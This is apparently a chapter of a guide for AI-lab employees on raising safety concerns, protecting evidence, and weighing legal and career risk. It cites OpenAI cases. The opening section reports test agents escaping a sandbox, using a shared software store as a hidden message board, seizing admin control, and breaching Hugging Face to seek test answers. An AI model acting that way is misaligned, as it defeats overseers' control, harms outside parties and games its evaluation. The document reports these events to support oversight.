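On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about monitoring months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the opening of the story. In emails seen by the newspaper, the employees wrote that nobody was appropriately monitoring OpenAI's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees, who did not have permission to speak publicly, said the company added no security measures afterwards.

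OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them, according to a Chinese summary of the story (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). He said OpenAI kept improving its safety work as its models became more capable, but realised it had to improve faster. It had slowed some of its AI development and was changing how it ran research and testing. OpenAI staff told the Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions.

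By then OpenAI had published its own technical report on the breach, in August. The models were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, inside an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently hoping to find the answers there. OpenAI's account includes several earlier signs of trouble:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
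- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and found agents using the message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **5 July:** The software store had failed under heavy use by agents, and responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July.
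- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It connected this to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, even though a team had seen it six weeks earlier. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

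The report also supports what the two employees had written. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on models doing coding work inside the company, and less on research and testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so filling the gap the employees had identified would probably have helped.

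The executives' decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Managers at a fast-growing company receive many warnings, and newspapers rarely report the ones that no incident followed, so we can't tell from this case how often such emails turn out to be right. But the executives could have turned on more monitoring without being sure that an attack was coming. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to training and testing of its leading models, so the measure was feasible.

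### A vague warning or an unwilling recipient

A disclosure can fail because the recipient can't tell what to do with it, or because the recipient understands it and would rather not act. An insider who mistakes one for the other will waste weeks, because adding dates and log entries helps a puzzled director but not an executive who has promised to release a model on the first of the month.

The recipient's reply is the best clue to why nobody has acted on a disclosure. A question like "Which models do you mean?" suggests that the disclosure was too vague, and the insider should answer with the missing facts. If the reply is "We don't have time for that before the launch," that suggests the recipient understood but has put the launch first, so the insider should take the same disclosure to somebody who isn't responsible for the launch.

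On this test, the OpenAI emails look more like a clear warning sent to people with a reason not to act. The executives reportedly answered with the release schedule and did not dispute the facts or ask for more. But the published account of the emails mentions only the "newest" models and says they lacked appropriate monitoring. If the emails didn't name a particular test or rule, a busy executive could more easily have treated them as another request for resources. A more specific email might not have persuaded the executives, but it would have been much more useful to the next person who read it.

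The late-May observation failed for another reason, because it never reached the leaders who needed it. On 27 June, the people who investigated the alert judged that the test could continue. OpenAI's planned changes address both problems. It intends to specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a test. It also now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An insider elsewhere can ask in advance who has the authority to stop a test at their own company, since that is hard to find out during an incident.

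### Making silence costly

An executive can ignore most warnings without consequences because nobody else knows about them, they request no specific action, and they set no deadline for a reply. An insider can change this by adding a few sentences to the disclosure.

In the invented example of Kestrel 3, the head of testing had replied on 12 June that the version tested and the version on sale were "close enough". The insider could now write to someone more senior:

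> *Illustration:* To Priya Nair, head of deployment, 15 June. You have the authority to order new tests or take Kestrel 3 off sale. Please compare the version identifiers in the results file and the release log, and tell me by 5 p.m. on 17 June whether they match. If they differ, please order the biological-weapons tests on the version now on sale, or tell me that you have decided not to. If I don't hear from you by that deadline, I will ask the board's safety committee on 18 June.

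The insider addressed the email to one person who can decide, so she can't assume that someone else is dealing with it. If it had gone to a leadership team, each member could have waited for the others. The insider needs to pick someone with authority over releases, because a manager without it can honestly reply that the decision isn't up to them.

The executive can answer the request with a yes or a no. She can also refuse, but only in writing and under her own name, and many people would rather spend an hour comparing two records than do that.

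Setting a deadline for a reply makes silence easier to interpret. Until 5 p.m. on 17 June the executive may simply be busy, but after that she has missed a deadline she knew about. To choose the date, the insider can start from the day harm could occur and subtract the time the next recipient would need. If a model goes on sale on 30 June and the board's committee needs a week to meet and order a delay, the insider has to hear from the executive by 23 June. For a model already on sale, the answer should come within days.

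A company's own timetable for responding to a report may be far too slow. If somebody had filed a misconduct report with OpenAI on 27 June, the day of the security alert, the company could have kept its promise by giving an update on 27 July, two weeks after the agents finished their attack on Hugging Face.

The written record also has legal value. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance only if it was made in good faith, and a company would find that much harder to claim if its head of deployment had received this email. After a conversation, the follow-up message can be short: "You told me this morning that there will be no new tests before the launch. Please correct me if I misunderstood."

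A covered employee in California can also file the disclosure through the company's anonymous channel. Unlike an email to one executive, this triggers the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires.

By naming the next recipient, the insider shows the executive that her silence won't end the matter. This can also sound like a threat, so the insider should state it as a plain next step and never attach a personal request, such as a promotion or a better severance payment. The insider should usually name only a recipient inside the company, because an executive who learns that a regulator is next has time to prepare a defence or tamper with the files. OpenAI, for example, tells its staff that they don't have to notify the company before going to an authority.

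If the deadline passes without a reply, the insider should go to the committee on 18 June as promised, because an executive who sees one deadline slip will expect the next to slip too. The committee should get the original disclosure with one added fact, which a director can check in the head of deployment's inbox: "I asked the head of deployment on 15 June to compare the two identifiers, and she has not replied."

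## Sharing evidence without breaking confidentiality duties

The records that would confirm or refute a disclosure usually belong to the company. In the Kestrel 3 example, a director has to compare the results file with the release log, and the insider has almost certainly signed a contract not to show either to outsiders. Such contracts often define confidential information to include nearly everything an employee learns at work. An insider who follows the contract strictly can state only a general concern, but copying the files would give the company a reason to fire them and perhaps to sue.

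The fact that confirms a disclosure is often the least sensitive thing in the file. Suppose the Kestrel 3 results file contains the test questions about biological weapons, the model's answers, the prompting method that produced the best answers, the names of the biologists who graded them, the server address and a version identifier. The insider needs to share only the identifier and the date, which would be useless to a rival or a terrorist.

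### Four kinds of secret

A *trade secret* is information, such as a training method, that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A confidentiality agreement usually covers much more. It's hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning that a company skipped a test, so the company would probably find it easier to sue over that disclosure for breach of contract than for theft of a trade secret.

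Personal data includes graders' names and users' conversations with a chatbot. An insider can often give a job title or a number of people instead of names, and name someone only when the recipient needs to interview them.

Security-sensitive details, such as the location of an unprotected server, help an attacker until the company fixes the problem. Dangerous technical knowledge, such as a model's correct explanation of how to make a virus spread more easily, never becomes safe to publish because it stays useful to terrorists. An office that receives such an explanation by email may also have nowhere secure to keep it.

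The invented examples below show how an insider can describe each kind of secret without handing it over.

| Kind of secret | What the record contains | What the disclosure can say |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The new training method for Kestrel 3 | "The team changed the training method after 29 May and did not repeat the tests." |
| Personal data | A named user's chat logs | "In 12 conversations in May, the model gave one user instructions for a weapon. The abuse team holds the logs." |
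| Security-sensitive detail | The address and password of a server | "About 900 people can open the store that holds the model's weights. The framework allows 50." |
| Dangerous knowledge | The model's answer about a virus | "Two biologists graded the answer as expert-level help on 28 May. The head of testing has their grading sheet." |

Sharing evidence without breaking confidentiality is harder when the confidential information is the source of the danger. In September 2026, reporters described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. An employee worried about that design could hardly explain why without revealing something about it. The best option is probably to report the effect, for example, "Our monitor caught 91% of planted misbehaviour in the last model and 64% in this one." A specialist might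 still guess the design from those figures, so even this report should go first to someone entitled to know.

### What a secrecy agreement cannot forbid

The law stops companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against some disclosures. Whether it does so depends mainly on who receives the information.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule also applies to unlisted companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. An insider at an AI lab could therefore tell the SEC that the lab had skipped a test after promising investors that it tests every release. But the rule doesn't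 apply to a letter to California's Attorney General, or to a danger that has nothing to do with investors. It also excludes most information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, and it gives nobody a general right to copy files.

The 2016 trade-secret statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), allows more recipients, because an insider can disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official. An insider who later sues over retaliation can use the secret in court under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts with employees and contractors. An employer that doesn't cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal trade-secret law.

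The statute has other gaps besides its failure to cover lawful dangers. It grants immunity only under trade-secret law, so a company may still argue that the insider broke a contract. It doesn't excuse someone who accessed a file without authorisation. The insider may also have to prove that they qualify. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the facts needed to show that he qualified had not yet been established. The judge also made him give up the documents.

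California's SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. Ana, the risk assessor in the earlier example, can therefore report the skipped test to the Attorney General even if her confidentiality agreement forbids it.

The European directive is the most generous. Under Article 21, people who report or publish information in the ways the directive allows do not violate any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They also aren't liable for how they got the information, unless getting it was itself a crime, such as hacking. A recital extends this to employees who copy documents they can lawfully open, or take them off the premises, even if their contract forbids it. Because of the necessity condition, Clara, the contractor in Berlin, could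 probably justify giving the AI Office the page with the version identifier, but not the whole folder of test questions. The directive also does not affect the rules on legal privilege and classified information.

None of these rules clearly protects an informal message to an outside researcher, who is neither an official nor the insider's lawyer. In Europe, the directive protects some disclosures to the public but apparently not a private message to an expert, so in an emergency an insider might be safer publishing a fact than asking a specialist about it. An insider who needs technical advice can ask a lawyer to hire an expert who is bound to secrecy. How far the trade-secret immunity would cover the expert is uncertain, but this route is still much safer than an informal conversation with a friend.

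### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

AI safety researchers regularly talk to people at other organisations, often as part of their jobs. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked at OpenAI on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records about the Hugging Face breach. Balesni also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term.

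The Information published its article about Astra on 1 September. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. That month, its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, reportedly with messages set to disappear. The company suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs.

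OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the Wall Street Journal reported it on 1 October. The first version of the story did not name them, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) records that the newspaper added their names later, citing anonymous sources. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

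On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and each posted a separate account on X. Korbak wrote that he was called into a meeting with the head of safety and told that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes posts in which he says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says the company did not tell him what he had said or when, and gave him nothing in writing.

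Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that he worked in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

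OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, with nothing to show which account they were for. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

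All three deny being the source of The Information's article, which they say undermined their work to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo being shared. They wrote that OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it. Balesni called the dismissals a pretext and said the company had punished them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

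OpenAI rejects that. On 9 October it posted that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a significant breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also released an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety, agreed with their recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also had reason to worry about leaks, since authorities had just arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

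OpenAI has not disclosed what information was mishandled, who received it or which policies the three broke. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies. It also found no report of an outside review of either account. METR declined to comment to NPR.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. But its statement that the misconduct "went beyond" contact with an evaluation group suggests that this contact was part of the case, which fits what Korbak says he was told. The researchers do not deny speaking to outsiders, but they do deny going beyond their jobs. The dispute is therefore largely about what the rules allowed in September.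 OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while it was under way.

OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the policies with their dates. This should reveal no secrets about its models. It has better reasons to keep the messages private, such as the researchers' privacy, possible lawsuits and, if its suspicion is right, the design it was trying to protect. Still, a director who received an equally vague accusation from an insider, with no document, date or rule, would have to send it back with questions. Wang's account is the easiest to check. The IT department should have her request, the email system may show when she opened the message, and the executive knows when she reported it.

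Koch and his co-authors point out that on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. They criticize the company for promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it. That criticism is fair if Korbak sent METR only what the investigation needed. But a company can sincerely support giving evaluators access while forbidding individual employees to decide what to send them. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut METR's access. The company says it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

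The researchers might struggle to win a whistleblowing claim based on these contacts alone. METR and Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of recipients, and the researchers say they were doing their ordinary work. Concerns they raised with managers or directors would be a stronger basis if they met the law's other conditions.

### The document Leopold Aschenbrenner shared

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

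The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers about six months earlier. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had wanted feedback, that colleagues often shared ideas this way, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already said much the same in public.

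Aschenbrenner had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent it to the board. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner said the human resources department formally warned him for doing so and asked him about his loyalty before he was fired. He said OpenAI told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

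Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed the sensitive parts before sharing anything, but OpenAI still accused both of mishandling confidential information. The planning date in Aschenbrenner's document shows how this can happen without anybody lying. A researcher may think a date is common knowledge, while an executive thinks it reveals the company's strategy. Careful redaction is good evidence that the author acted honestly, but it doesn't prove the company gave permission.

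The memo would have been much easier to defend than the brainstorming document, because directors are entitled to know about weak security. But an employer that can point to a document shared without approval has another reason for the dismissal. Under SB 53, a company can win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure, and an unrelated leak might provide that proof. An insider preparing a disclosure should therefore be especially careful about sharing any other document.

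### Describing a record instead of moving it

Whistleblower support groups recommend giving Congress a "roadmap" of documents at first contact. A roadmap is also the safest way to use a confidential record with other officials. A regulator can then demand the original from the company, and the original is better evidence than an insider's copy because nobody can claim that the insider altered it.

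The main risk is that someone deletes the record before the recipient can get it. An insider who fears this should tell the recipient, who can order the company to preserve its files before asking for any of them. The insider can also give a lawyer a dated written account of what the record contains. Keeping private notes at home is less safe, because notes about confidential material are normally confidential too.

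If a recipient needs a document, it's usually better to type the relevant lines into a new file than to cover the rest with black boxes. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages, and reporters recovered the text by copying and pasting it. A shared file can also contain comments, earlier versions and its author's name. The insider should mark every cut with a note such as "I have removed two lines about the training method", so that nobody thinks the omission was meant to mislead.

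Someone whose job includes talking to outsiders should get written permission for each document. An employee of the company that makes Kestrel 3 might write:

> *Illustration (to the head of safety, 3 September):* Tomorrow I would like to send our outside evaluator the attached two-page summary of the monitoring results, which answers its question of 1 September. I have removed the model's design and all names. Please tell me in writing whether I may send it and whether I may answer follow-up questions by phone.

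The last request matters because people tend to reveal more in conversation than in a document they have checked. The answer also needs to come from someone authorized under the policy to give it. Balesni says he kept his managers informed throughout, and OpenAI still dismissed him.

The employee should then keep the permission and the messages on the company's own systems. Disappearing messages look suspicious in routine work with an evaluator, and they delete the whole conversation, which could clear the employee if the company later alleges that they revealed a model's design. Such messages do make sense when a frightened person first contacts a lawyer or reporter.

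Asking the company for permission to share evidence only works when the insider doesn't need to hide the contact from it. A company is unlikely to approve a report that accuses it of breaking the law, and asking would reveal who planned to make the report. An insider making such a report should choose a recipient to whom disclosures are legally protected, and speak to a lawyer before copying, forwarding or printing anything.

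The lawyer will want to know how the insider got the document and who else has seen it. Both are among the factors a US appeal court set out in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), where an employee had sent her lawyers confidential files about customers' claims. The court also considered what the documents contained, why she had handed them over, what the company's privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. She lost, partly because the files had nothing to do with the pay discrimination lawsuit for which her lawyers had requested documents. Several of these factors will count against an insider who searches folders outside their own work hoping to find something useful.

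Lawyers can also help if the company asks to see an employee's personal phone. California generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' private messages, except those the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. The employee can ask for the request in writing and for time to get advice. They should not delete anything in the meantime, because doing so could harm them more than the messages themselves.

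### How details identify their author

A single fact, such as who was on call, can nearly identify an anonymous insider, but more often the company has to combine several. Suppose 400 people can open the Kestrel 3 results file. The access log shows that 30 of them opened it before 10 June, and 12 of those 30 knew that training had continued for another ten days. Only one of the 12 emailed the head of testing on 10 June. If the disclosure mentions that email, the company can identify the whistleblower in a few minutes.

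Ordinary details can also identify a whistleblower when combined. A fact that applies to half the staff halves the list of suspects. Ten such facts, if independent of each other, are enough to pick out one person among about a thousand (2^10 = 1,024).

Investigators used this method in 2017 to find Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who had mailed a secret report to a news website. A reporter showed the government a copy, and creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it. Winner was the only one whose work computer showed email contact with the website. Those emails were unrelated to the report, but they were enough to lead investigators to her.

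Wording can also identify a source. A company can send slightly different versions of a memo to different teams, so an exact quotation may show which team it came from. OpenAI's leak-tracing version of ChatGPT presumably works best when a news story copies the language of an internal document. Insiders should paraphrase documents and avoid their own distinctive expressions.

Reopening a file to check a detail adds an entry to the access log just before the disclosure arrives. It's better to write "in late May" from memory than to look up the exact date the night before.

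These precautions can make a disclosure harder to check, but the insider can avoid much of this problem by asking the regulator to request more records than it needs. A regulator who demands "the results file of 30 May" reveals that its source knew about that file. One who demands all safety test results and release logs for Kestrel 3 from 1 May to 30 June will get the same file without revealing what the source knew. The company will take longer to answer and the regulator will have more to read, so a broad request suits a slow investigation better than an emergency.

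An insider can also give some details to the recipient alone. The disclosure might state only what the records show, while a separate note marked "do not share with the company" explains how the insider knows. The SEC lets people submit tips anonymously through a lawyer, who can pass on the agency's questions. Before a journalist asks the company for comment, the insider and the journalist should agree on which details the journalist will mention.

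Secrecy can't protect everyone, because a company looking for a source may suspect the wrong people. Korbak had investigated why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and Balesni also worked on monitoring, so both were natural suspects once an article on that subject appeared, whether or not either had spoken to a reporter. Before including a detail that only five people know, an insider should consider what might happen to the other four.

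## What speaking up costs the insider

A company that identifies who made a disclosure may fire them, and an AI researcher can lose more in shares than in salary. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that *vest*, meaning employees earn them gradually over several years. Employees who leave normally forfeit any unvested shares. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have received equity worth close to $1 million. The company offered it to him anyway if he signed the exit documents, and he refused.

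Legal fees can be just as frightening because nobody can predict how large they will be. Kenny and Fotaki, in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018, all of whom had left their roles because of what they reported. Of the 40 who estimated their legal costs, 10 had spent more than £100,000 and 5 had spent less than £1,000. Two-fifths of those who estimated their time had put more than 1,000 hours into their cases, about six months of full-time work.

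About two-thirds of the 92 respondents said their mental health had worsened, and a similar share said their physical health had. One woman the researchers interviewed had moved in with her parents at 53. These figures probably overstate the usual damage, because the researchers found many respondents through support groups, which people tend to approach when things have gone badly. Kenny and Fotaki suggest the figures instead understate it, because people with such contacts get more help than most.

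Reputation matters more in AI than in most industries, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and their researchers know one another. In a 2019 article, Yaël Eisenstat, once Facebook's head of election integrity, accused the company of letting political operatives mislead voters. She says her career then stalled for years, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta & Twitter* (2025). *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations.

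Some insiders also risk their right to live in the country. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has at most 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, switch to another status or leave. A spouse and children may hold visas that depend on the researcher's. Since a retaliation case can take years, even a researcher who wins might have to follow it from abroad. An insider in this position should see an immigration lawyer before making the disclosure.

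Anyone who leaves also loses influence over the work, and a disclosure may reduce the influence of colleagues who stay. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who objected to the Right to Warn letter, also argued that it disrupted a "trust equilibrium" in the field. Laboratory leaders who come to see safety researchers as likely leakers may keep them away from sensitive work. This is a good reason to take confidential facts to a regulator before a newspaper, but a weaker reason to say nothing, since safety staff who can never report a broken rule don't have much influence to protect.

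### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress and resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign a promise not to criticise it. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Kokotajlo says the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested shares in 60 days if he refused. He valued the shares at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* records that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

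He and his wife decided that he shouldn't sign, even though refusing could mean giving up most of what their family owned. He had no particular disclosure in mind, and wrote that May that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would say.

According to AIWI, OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. Outsiders didn't know because the agreement also forbade people to acknowledge that it existed, as the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper explained in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The public could therefore learn of the clause only from somebody who refused to sign. Kokotajlo confirmed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May 2024, and Vox published its investigation six days later.

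OpenAI also put pressure on people who hesitated. One former employee declined to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. According to Vox, the company then stopped saying it could cancel his shares and instead warned that it could exclude him from future share sales. This threat was nearly as serious, because the shares have no public market and employees depend on the company to arrange a sale. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which is little time to find a lawyer and decide what to do about a family's main asset.

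Sam Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they signed. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Within days, leaked documents suggested that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, Gizmodo reported. The documents weaken Altman's account but don't disprove it, because someone can sign a long corporate document without noticing one clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025).

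On 23 May OpenAI sent former staff a memo confirming that they, including Kokotajlo, would keep their vested shares. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that the company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release for a majority of past employees. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have publicly confirmed their release. The others may have had no reason to announce it.

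OpenAI's promise covered only vested shares. It would not have helped Aschenbrenner, and it does not protect a current employee's three years of unvested shares.

### Anthropic's agreements and the terms today

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also made departing staff promise not to criticise it or mention the promise. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had been removing such terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

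McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear on that last point. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, disputed this, saying that his own agreement had stated very explicitly that he could not discuss its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. The reported cases involved severance agreements, unlike OpenAI's threat to shares people had already earned, but a secret promise of this kind keeps safety criticism from the public just as effectively.

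Both companies now say they have dropped these clauses from their standard paperwork. In January 2026, according to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute's index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, so outsiders can't tell whether their contracts restrict whistleblowing.

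A company can change its standard terms again, and some people negotiate individual ones. Before making a disclosure, an insider should therefore read the contract they signed on joining, the rules of the share plan, and any exit agreement the company offers. They should read the share plan most closely, because it may let the company buy back shares or decide who can take part in a sale.

### What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

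*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that this figure describes only 17 people. If three of them had fared better, it would have been about 65%. They had also all exposed major public scandals, which gave their employers unusual reasons to be angry. On the other hand, employees who expected the worst treatment probably never spoke, so the study couldn't count what they would have suffered.

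Dey and colleagues followed a much larger group, up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. This US law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep a share of the money recovered. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them. About 16% reported harassment, 10% threats and 6% demotion, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

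Their later careers went better than the earlier study suggests. The researchers found professional networking profiles for 89 of them. These people took about a year on average to find a new job. For 52% the new job was as good as the old one or better, for 10% it was worse, and 21% became self-employed. Eight years on, 42% worked in a different industry. People who keep a networking profile up to date are probably more employable than those who don't, so these results may overstate how well the whole group did.

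The study also compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. It found no meaningful difference in divorces, but the whistleblowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower, even ten years later. This figure may understate the loss, because the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Somebody whose pay halved but who stayed in the same house would show almost no loss. In a later summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos add that the losses fell mostly on rank-and-file employees, and that managers did not appear to suffer substantial ones.

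Outcomes were much worse in Kenny and Fotaki's survey. Income fell for 40 of the 60 people who gave figures and rose for 11, and those who spent time unemployed were out of work for three and a half years on average. But the survey excluded everyone who had kept their role. Together, the studies suggest that identified whistleblowers have a serious chance of losing their jobs, that many then find comparable work, and that a minority suffer losses from which they may never recover.

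Surveys of ordinary workers help explain why few people speak up. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans for *Trust @Work* (2026), and a third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting a problem. In a 2024 EY survey, more than half of the respondents who had reported misconduct said they had felt pressure not to.

People are deterred from reporting about as much by the belief that nobody will act as by fear of retaliation. Among employees who hadn't reported unethical behaviour, 22% told Gallup they thought nobody would act and 20% said they feared retaliation. Stronger legal protection would therefore address only part of the problem. An insider who can name the record that would settle the matter has more reason to expect action.

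### How far these findings apply to AI

AI researchers have scarcer skills than a hospital billing clerk, and a rival laboratory may not mind that a candidate criticised its competitor. Several people who signed the Right to Warn letter have done well, according to AIWI. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler moved to Anthropic, Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton and Kokotajlo run non-profits. But their letter alleged no particular breach, and most of them had already left the company they were criticising. Their careers are therefore weak evidence of what happens to someone who takes a log file to a regulator while still employed at the laboratory.

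AI insiders are worse off than fraud whistleblowers in two other ways. A fraud whistleblower can often do similar work in another industry, whereas a safety researcher who leaves the few leading laboratories loses access to the models they study. A fraud case also usually ends with a settlement or a verdict that can restore the whistleblower's reputation. But if a researcher warns of a dangerous model and the company quietly fixes it, there may never be public proof that the researcher was right.

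The average income loss in the False Claims Act study was at most $6,500 a year. An AI researcher could lose that much in shares that would have vested in one week.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose the maker of Kestrel 3 fires Ana, the risk assessor from the earlier example, over a specific disclosure. Every number here is invented. Ana earns $400,000 a year and has $1.2 million of unvested shares, a third of which vest each year. She spends nine months out of work and then joins a non-profit at $240,000 a year. Her case takes two years and costs $150,000 in legal fees. The example ignores tax, interest and changes in the share price.

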